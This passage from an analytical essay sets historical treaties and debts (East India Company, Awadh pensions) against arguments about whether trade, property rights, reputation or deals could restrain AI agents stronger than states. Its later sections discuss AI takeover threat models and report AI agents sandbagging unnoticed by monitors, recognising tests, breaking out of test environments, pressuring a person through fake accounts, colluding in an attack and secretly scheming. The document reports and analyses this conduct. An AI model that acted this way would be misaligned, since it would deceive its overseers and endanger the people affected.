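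This would also explain why the Company treated the emperor's tribute and the Bengal nawabs' allowance differently from the pensions. All three were promises to pay money every year, but the emperor and the nawabs held political settlements, which no investor would have mistaken for bonds. This explanation is inferred from how the loans were set up. No government tried to stop the pensions, so we don't know how investors would have reacted.

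Who was to receive the money also mattered. A loan repayable to the king's treasury would probably have disappeared in 1856, because the Company took over his government's assets and would have owed the money to itself. When the raja of Tanjore died without a son, the Company seized all his property, and the Privy Council ruled that no court could ask whether this was just. The Awadh pensions belonged to hundreds of private people, who kept their claims after the kingdom ended.

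The law then gave these claims more weight. The act of 1858 made the Company's treaties binding on the Crown and let people sue the government as they could have sued the Company. In Malka Jahan's case in 1889, the Privy Council described the arrangement as "a contract or treaty between two sovereign powers". A similar description had ended the nawab of the Carnatic's case in 1793, but it did not end this one, because the government was already paying and the judges only had to decide which relatives should receive the money.

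The low cost certainly helped keep the payments going. The loan of 1825 cost 500,000 rupees a year, less than a fifth of the emperor's tribute, and inflation made it cheaper with each generation. But cost is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Malka Jahan's pension continued through the revolt of 1857 and the heavy expense of suppressing it. Convenience is not a good explanation either. Lorimer wrote that distributing the money in Iraq had caused the British representative in Baghdad "grave and incessant difficulty", although some British diplomats hoped to use the money to gain influence over the clergy.

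### Treaties after the revolt

The revolt also changed how Britain treated the remaining Indian rulers. Many of them had stayed loyal in 1857 or helped to suppress the revolt, and the government now knew how dangerous it was to frighten them. In November 1858 Queen Victoria proclaimed that she would keep the Company's treaties with them and did not want more territory. Britain interfered in their affairs constantly and sometimes deposed a ruler, but it annexed almost none of the several hundred states over the next ninety years. Britain was far stronger than any of them throughout, but it kept this promise because it needed their support to govern the rest of India.

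That need ended when Britain left India in 1947. Parliament declared that Britain's treaties with the rulers would lapse on the day of independence, and the rulers could not prevent it. Most had to join India, whose constitution guaranteed them yearly payments in return for their states. In 1971 India amended the constitution and stopped these payments, though it kept paying interest on the Awadh loans.

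## Whether these means would bind AI agents stronger than states

Britain left the Indian rulers their states for as long as it needed their support. An AI agent that outmatched every government might need much less from humans. No such agent exists yet, and today's agents run on computers that companies own and governments can reach. People who worry about such agents imagine one that could defeat any force sent against it and evade any court order. Even an agent that strong could neither sue nor be sued under current law, which treats AI systems as property. Schelling thought a firm had to be open to lawsuits before anyone would do business with it. Several writers have nevertheless argued that self-interest would lead such an agent to keep its bargains, or at least to spare the people it could rob.

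### Taxing people instead of robbing them

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, imagines an AI that gives no weight to human welfare. It wants zinc to make paperclips, and humans own the zinc. If governments could punish theft without unacceptable losses, the AI would buy what it needed. Thompson then assumes that nobody can punish it and looks for other reasons it might hold back.

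Competition could help bind AI agents stronger than states. Suppose several equally strong AIs each control a region, and people can move part of their production between regions. An AI that takes everything drives producers to its neighbours, so it may do better by taking a smaller share every year. German merchants put the same kind of pressure on Bruges when they moved their trade to Aardenburg. The pressure disappears if people cannot leave, or if the AIs agree not to compete for them.

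Even an AI without rivals has a reason for restraint if it wants people to keep producing. Suppose that seizing everything yields 100 once and only 10 a year afterwards, because people who have lost everything have little to work with and little reason to try. Taxing them yields 30 a year for ever. Write S for the yield from seizing everything, R for the yearly yield after that, and T for the yearly tax. The AI taxes people if

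T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + Rδ/(1 − δ), which is the same as δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − R).

With these figures, the AI will keep taxing rather than seize everything only if its discount factor is at least 70/90, or about 0.78. At 0.9, taxing is worth 300 and seizing is worth 190. At 0.7, taxing is worth 100 and seizing is worth 123, so the AI takes everything.

Thompson expects such an AI to be patient, because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. But an AI that expects its developers to retrain it, or a rival to overtake it, has less reason to be patient, like a king who may not live to need another loan. An AI's patience also depends on the return it could earn on what it seized. At 30 per cent a year, a gain next year would be worth only 1/1.3, or 0.77, of the same gain now, and the AI would seize everything however long it expected to last.

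The weakest premise is that the AI still wants what humans make. In the example, the AI gets only 10 a year after seizing everything because it relies on people to run the mines. If its own machines could do more of the work, it would choose taxation only if it were more patient.

| Yearly yield after seizing everything | Lowest discount factor at which the AI taxes |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 0.88 |
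| 25 | 0.93 |
| 30 or more | None |

The Jewish lenders in Barzel's account of medieval England had the same problem, since they were safe only while the king could not do their work himself.

An AI that taxes people has not promised them anything. Thompson accepts that it might enslave them, but argues that a patient owner would still provide food, medical care and education if these made them more productive. He also suggests that the AI might commit to a fixed tax to encourage people to produce more. Nobody could enforce that commitment, so people would have to rely on the AI wanting revenue the following year.

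### Payment before the goods exist

In the bleakest version of the model, the AI has only one chance to take from humans, so it doesn't care about later taxes. For this case, Thompson draws on the economist Peter Leeson's study of people who traded with bandits in west central Africa before colonial rule. Because the AI would take any surplus, humans produce only enough to live on. This leaves no surplus to steal, and they offer to produce more, such as by mining zinc, if the AI pays first.

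Suppose the AI could gain 8 by ignoring humans and using its energy elsewhere, or 10 from zinc that arrives later. It pays in advance if it values the later delivery at least 80% as much as an immediate one. The strong party therefore performs first, which reverses the order of a loan to a king. The humans have good reason to deliver, since the AI could collect the debt by force.

The scheme depends on several conditions that would be hard to meet. The model treats humanity as a single player, but millions of separate producers would have to keep their output low, and each would be tempted to produce a little more for personal gain. The model also leaves out the possibility that the AI would threaten to hurt people unless they produced. Finally, the AI would have to pay with something it could not take back when it seized the zinc, such as the formula for a medicine.

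Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from humans but harms them as a side effect, for example through pollution. He suggests that humans could pay it to stop, but it is hard to see what they could offer an AI that needs nothing from them.

### What humans might still sell

Thompson's model and Salib and Goldstein's legal proposal both rely on comparative advantage to explain why a superior AI might still trade. A person or an AI has a comparative advantage in a job if they give up less by doing it than others would. A top lawyer may hire an accountant to do her taxes even if she could do them faster, because she earns more by spending the time on her clients.

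Salib and Goldstein apply this to an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers, of which there are infinitely many. Suppose maintaining a server would take an hour of one computer chip's time, in which the AI could find primes worth 100 to it. A person will do the job for goods that cost the AI 5 to make, so the AI hires the person, even though it would do the job better. If the AI becomes more capable, an hour of its time becomes more valuable and hiring people saves it more.

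This works only while people don't use up what the AI is short of. They don't need its chips, but they do need energy. If the energy that keeps one worker alive could instead run chips that find primes worth 200, the AI would rather have the energy than the worker's labor. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let humans "starve in the dark". They suggest that a more capable AI might solve its energy shortage, for example by building fusion reactors, but it could then run short of something else that humans need.

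Daniel Filan raised two further objections with Salib in episode 44 of his podcast AXRP. The wage an AI would offer people might be too low to live on, and explaining a job to a human might cost more than the job was worth. Salib agreed that both could happen.

### Many small contracts

Salib and Goldstein want the law to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue. Courts could not enforce a promise of peace, but they could enforce ordinary sales, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine. In their example, a surprise attack is worth 5,000 to the side that makes it, and each sale is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 sales, each side has gained more from trade than it would have from an attack.

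This calculation leaves out discounting, which can keep peace from being the better choice no matter how many sales there are. Salib and Goldstein are therefore not quite right that discounting would generally just increase the number of sales needed. If the discount factor from one sale to the next is 0.999, even an endless series of sales is worth only 3,000. For peace to be the better choice, the factor has to be at least 0.9994. With one sale a day, this corresponds to a yearly discount factor of about 0.80, which a long-lived AI might well have, but with one sale a week it corresponds to 0.97, which is much more demanding.

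Peace also depends on what each side expects. A side that expects an attack does better to attack first or at the same time than to be caught unprepared, so two sides that both prefer trade may still fight. Salib and Goldstein think that legal rights would help by showing AIs that humans intend to keep trading.

Property would also give an AI something to lose. Salib told Filan that the main penalty available today is to switch an AI off or retrain it, which does little to deter one that expects this anyway. A court could fine an AI that has savings, and fine it more for a worse breach. Such an AI has a larger K in the condition for keeping a promise.

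However, the proposal would not restrain the strongest agents. Salib and Goldstein concede that cooperation fails with an AI that could defeat humans with trivial losses and had no use for human labor. Their argument applies to an AI that might lose a war or win only with heavy losses. That could include AIs far more capable than any human, but not one that completely outmatches states.

### Why Salib wants more than reputation

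Filan asked why reputation would not be enough for AIs too, since most customers never sue anybody. When his own phone was stolen in Britain recently, going back to pursue the matter would have cost him more than the phone. Salib agreed that reputation is much of what keeps people to their bargains in an ordinary economy, but he argued that it works better among people who deal with each other repeatedly than between strangers. Someone who pays an unknown seller $6,000 for a home battery wants to be able to sue if it never arrives.

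Reputation also depends on law more than it seems to. Salib asked Filan to imagine Apple if it could not enforce a large contract or complain when somebody with its passwords emptied its bank accounts. An AI is in this position today, because its owner can legally take whatever it earns. Even an AI with an excellent record may therefore be unable to promise anything that requires it to have money next year.

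Salib's more damaging concession was that if both sides could foresee a date in the near future after which humans had nothing to offer in trade, each would expect a conflict then. The conflict would therefore start now, by the same backward reasoning that rules out loans to a borrower who will one day stop needing credit. The expected shift in power would give humans a further reason to fight early, while they could still win.

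An uncertain end to trade weakens the reason to keep a promise less than a known end date does. If trade has a 5 per cent chance each year of ending for good, the earlier borrower's discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.855, and its future dealings are worth 47 instead of 72, which still gives it some reason to keep its promise. Salib hopes that AIs would meanwhile accept laws that slowed their progress in return for the right to trade, but an AI confident of soon being much stronger would have little reason to agree.

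### Fear of being next

In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi argues that AIs with property of their own would leave humans' property alone, because robbing one group of owners makes every other owner less secure. His argument does not assume that AIs will want to hire humans, who might do no useful work and live on income from their land and shares.

Assadi's example is Alaska, where owners other than the federal government hold property worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to take all of it, and they would win a war if Alaskans resisted. He thinks the main reason they don't is that everybody else would wonder who was next, and would stop working and investing.

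Alaskans do useful work, though, and Filan, in episode *48*, asked Assadi why AIs could not protect everyone who was still productive and rob the rest. Assadi replied that every AI should expect newer AIs to make it unproductive one day, leaving it with savings but no work, like the humans. An AI that helped to rob humans for being unproductive would set a precedent for robbing it later. This argument assumes that AI progress continues and that older AIs cannot keep up by upgrading themselves. Assadi suggested that if AIs could upgrade themselves indefinitely, humans might be able to as well, but Filan thought it would be much easier for AIs.

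The argument depends most on whether AIs would see an attack on humans as a threat to themselves. Like pensioners whose government defaults only on foreigners, they might think they were safe because they were clearly different from the victims. Assadi recognises that his argument would fail if only AIs had property rights, but he doubts this will happen because he expects most coalitions to contain both humans and AIs.

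Owners do not always act when they have reason to be afraid, either. The Ricciardi kept serving Edward I after he expelled England's Jews, and then lost their own assets to him.

Assadi also concedes that his argument fails if one AI gets so far ahead that it needs nobody else, or if some AIs learn to act together so well that they no longer need property rights to keep the peace among themselves. He put the chance that AI software would very rapidly improve itself at 5 to 10 per cent. He expected slow change partly because the best models could not yet replace junior programmers. But by late 2026 AI wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies, so humans and AIs may have less time to build a shared economy than he expected. He told Filan that the risk of human extinction or enslavement was perhaps 5 to 10 per cent even with AI property rights, and maybe twice that without them.

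### The Tasmanian objection

A common objection is that societies with better technology have often robbed and killed those without it. Assadi replies that conquerors seldom took everything, and that some Indian royal houses kept their lands until 1948. The hardest case for him is Tasmania, which rising seas had cut off from Australia about 12,000 years ago. European colonists, who began to arrive around 1800, killed many of the Tasmanians and sent most of the survivors to a penal colony, where nearly all of them died. Assadi thinks this may have been a total expropriation that served the colonists' interests.

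His reply, as he explained it to Filan, is that the technological gap was enormous from the moment the colonists arrived, and the two peoples had never shared a system of property. AIs would instead start with abilities closer to those of humans. If the law let them own property from the beginning, their own wealth would depend on that law by the time they were far stronger than humans.

Assadi agreed that the gap between humans and AIs would probably become as large eventually, so the first part of the reply works only for a time. After that, the reply depends on the shared system of property, and the East India Company's history gives this mixed support. The Company had prospered under Mughal licence and still took over Bengal once it was stronger, but it kept paying the Awadh pensions after annexing Awadh. If AIs behaved similarly, people might keep some of their savings while losing control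 of their governments.

A strong party may also break a bargain when it would do better to keep it. Assadi argued that the United States harmed itself by removing the Cherokees despite its treaties with them, because other tribes then had less reason to trust its offers. Filan worried that one such breach could set off others. He suggested that each AI might have a 0.5 per cent chance of robbing humans. With 200 AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one would do so is 63 per cent, and the rest would then have less reason to respect human property. Assadi answered that AIs might police one another to protect the system.

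### A record that belongs to somebody

Reputation restrained Philip II partly because he could not take on a new identity. An AI agent may be able to copy itself, delete the original and reappear under another name. If its future dealings are worth 72, but it can get equally good terms under a new identity for 5, it loses only 5 by cheating. Bulow and Rogoff made the same point about a country that can easily change lenders.

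Traders could give unknown agents poor terms until they build up a record, much as investors were wary of governments that had never borrowed before. Traders could also require identification. Researchers have proposed IDs for AI agents, an idea Filan raised in his interview with Salib. Salib said that he and Goldstein were studying whether company law could give an AI a lasting legal identity. Any such system needs an issuer that the agent cannot deceive or take over.

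Copying an AI agent may sometimes make reputation more effective. If a thousand copies trade under one name, one dishonest copy damages business for all of them. But this restrains a copy only if it cares what happens to the others. Retraining causes a different problem, because the agent's behaviour changes while its name and reputation stay the same.

Others must also be able to notice a breach. In 2026 a leading developer reported that one of its models had done worse work on some tasks without saying so, and that its monitors had mostly missed this. Evaluators have found that models often recognise when they are being tested, so good conduct in a test is weak evidence of how an agent will behave when it thinks nobody is watching.

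### Keeping a refusal together

Humans could refuse to supply an AI with electricity, chips or labour. Salib and Goldstein's model, like Thompson's, treats humanity as a single player, though Salib told Filan that a two-player model would not be accurate in the real world. An AI could offer one government a new weapon, or one company a valuable drug, in return for running its software. That government or company would get the whole benefit but share the danger with everyone else.

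No group of states has the kind of power over every country and company with a large data centre that the Hansa had over Cologne. As more hospitals, banks and power stations come to depend on AI, people will also find it harder to keep refusing to deal with AI agents, and could end up as stuck as the banks that had lent heavily to Mexico.

A refusal by other AIs might be more effective than one by humans, because a strong AI could still need their work after it no longer needed ours. If Assadi is right, fear for their own property would give these AIs a reason to refuse. The strong AI could try to divide them by offering some of them a share of what it took.

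### Who could hold an AI's collateral

Like the Citgo shares in their New York vault, an AI agent's collateral would have to be kept out of its owner's reach, in a place the agent couldn't break into and by a holder it couldn't persuade. During tests in 2026, AI agents much weaker than states broke into computers outside the test, and one made fake accounts to pressure a person. Storing an asset offline would protect it from hacking, but an agent could still deceive, bribe or threaten the people guarding it. Another AI might be a better guard, but somebody would have to make sure it stayed honest.

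The earlier formula, K = V(s − e), also implies that the threat of losing its resources deters an AI less if it expects to lose them anyway. Suppose an AI values its computing resources at 100. It thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that humans will take them if it rebels (s), and a 60 per cent chance that they will take them even if it doesn't (e), because they plan to replace it with a newer model. Rebelling then adds only 30 to its expected loss. A promise not to shut it down would help if the AI believed it, but Salib and Goldstein doubt that it would, because keeping the promise would be expensive for humans.

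Salib and Goldstein also mention a possible "dead hand", a system that would automatically destroy resources an AI wanted if it took over. Those resources would be a hostage in Williamson's sense. Because the system would be automatic, the threat wouldn't depend on defeated people choosing to carry it out. For the threat to work, the AI would have to know about the system in advance and be unable to disable it. Russia did not know in advance that its reserves would be frozen. A false alarm could be disastrous for everyone.

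### Courts, banks and data centres

A court could order a data centre to stop running an agent, or a bank to freeze its account, much as Judge Griesa barred a New York bank from passing on Argentina's payments. Such an order would work only if the agent depended on companies within the court's reach. An agent that had copied itself to computers in another country, or controlled its own power stations and chip factories, could ignore it.

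Courts are also slow compared with an AI, which could give the AI the kind of head start that distance gave the East India Company's men in Bengal. If an AI did a week of human work every hour, it would do almost 14 years' worth in the month a court might take to hear an urgent case. An order would need to take effect automatically, or within minutes, to be of much use.

For now AI agents are as exposed as the Company was in London, since they run in data centres that governments can inspect and close. A state could treat access to computing power like a charter and grant it for short periods, so that the agent always depended on the next renewal. But this would work only if the state were willing to refuse renewal. Parliament hesitated for years to act against a profitable company, and an AI that ran much of an economy would be even harder to refuse.

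### AIs that watch one another

Humans would need another AI as an ally to use force against an AI stronger than states, and that ally might stay in charge afterwards, as Britain did in Egypt. Several AIs of similar strength that checked one another would be safer, provided they did not combine against humans.

Assadi gives reasons to expect that AIs would find it difficult to make reliable agreements with one another. Each AI would have secrets about its own strength, and none could easily prove that it would keep an agreement. Showing the others its code would not prove this, because neural networks are hard to interpret even for the AIs that run on them. AIs might jointly build another AI to enforce their agreement, but one of them could plant a hidden flaw in it. The same difficulties would hamper AIs that wanted to work together to protect humans.

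In 2026, however, large numbers of agents that were supposed to be working in isolation found a way to exchange messages, and many then joined the same attack on an outside company. This suggests that using many copies of one model is a poor way to divide power. The agents came from a single developer, so the episode does not show that AIs with different makers and goals would do the same.

An AI that monitors a stronger agent also needs a reason to report what it sees and a power that the agent cannot easily take back. If the agent can retrain or switch off its overseers, they restrain it about as much as a council restrains a dictator who can dismiss it. If the overseers would share in the gains from a takeover, they have less reason to report it, just as a parliament full of landowners has less reason to oppose a default that would lower their taxes.

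### Paying misaligned AIs to come forward

Some researchers want to make bargains before any AI becomes this strong. A schemer is an AI that secretly works against the people who control it. In *Making deals with early schemers*, Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and a colleague propose paying schemers to reveal themselves and cooperate. The proposal, published by the AI safety group Redwood Research, includes a hypothetical example set in March 2028. An AI company has automated its software engineering, and its safety team cannot tell whether the model doing the work is scheming. A more powerful model is already on the way.

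An AI that was sure it could take over would probably refuse a deal. But Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* reports the argument that an AI strong enough to try, but unsure of winning, might cooperate if it had the option. Suppose it values control of the world at 1,000, has a 10 per cent chance of getting it, and gets nothing if it fails. An attempt is then worth 100 to it. If humans promise something it values at 150, and it thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that they will keep their promise, the offer is worth 120 and it accepts. At 60 per cent, the offer is worth 90 and it refuses. An AI with an even chance of taking over would accept only an offer worth more than 500 after allowing for the chance that humans break their promise.

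Humans are still the stronger side in such a deal, so the AI has to worry that they will break their promises. It may be unable to tell a real offer from a test. The company could retrain the AI as soon as it confessed, and the AI could not sue for payment. A company also cannot bind future governments, which rules out most promises about the distant future. Immediate payment, for example in computing time that the AI can use as it likes, would avoid many of these problems.

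The AI's own promises are even harder to rely on. If it reveals a flaw it hid in a company's code, engineers can check that flaw the same day, although it may have kept quiet about another. They would find it much harder to judge whether its safety research was its best work. They could not check a promise never to seize power until the AI had broken it, and one copy's promise might not bind the other copies or a retrained successor. *If Anyone Builds It* objects that a superintelligence would have no reason to honour an agreement it made when it was weaker. That objection is strong against a promise never to seize power, but much weaker against a sale in which the AI hands over the evidence at once, because the AI has already done its part by the time it grows stronger.
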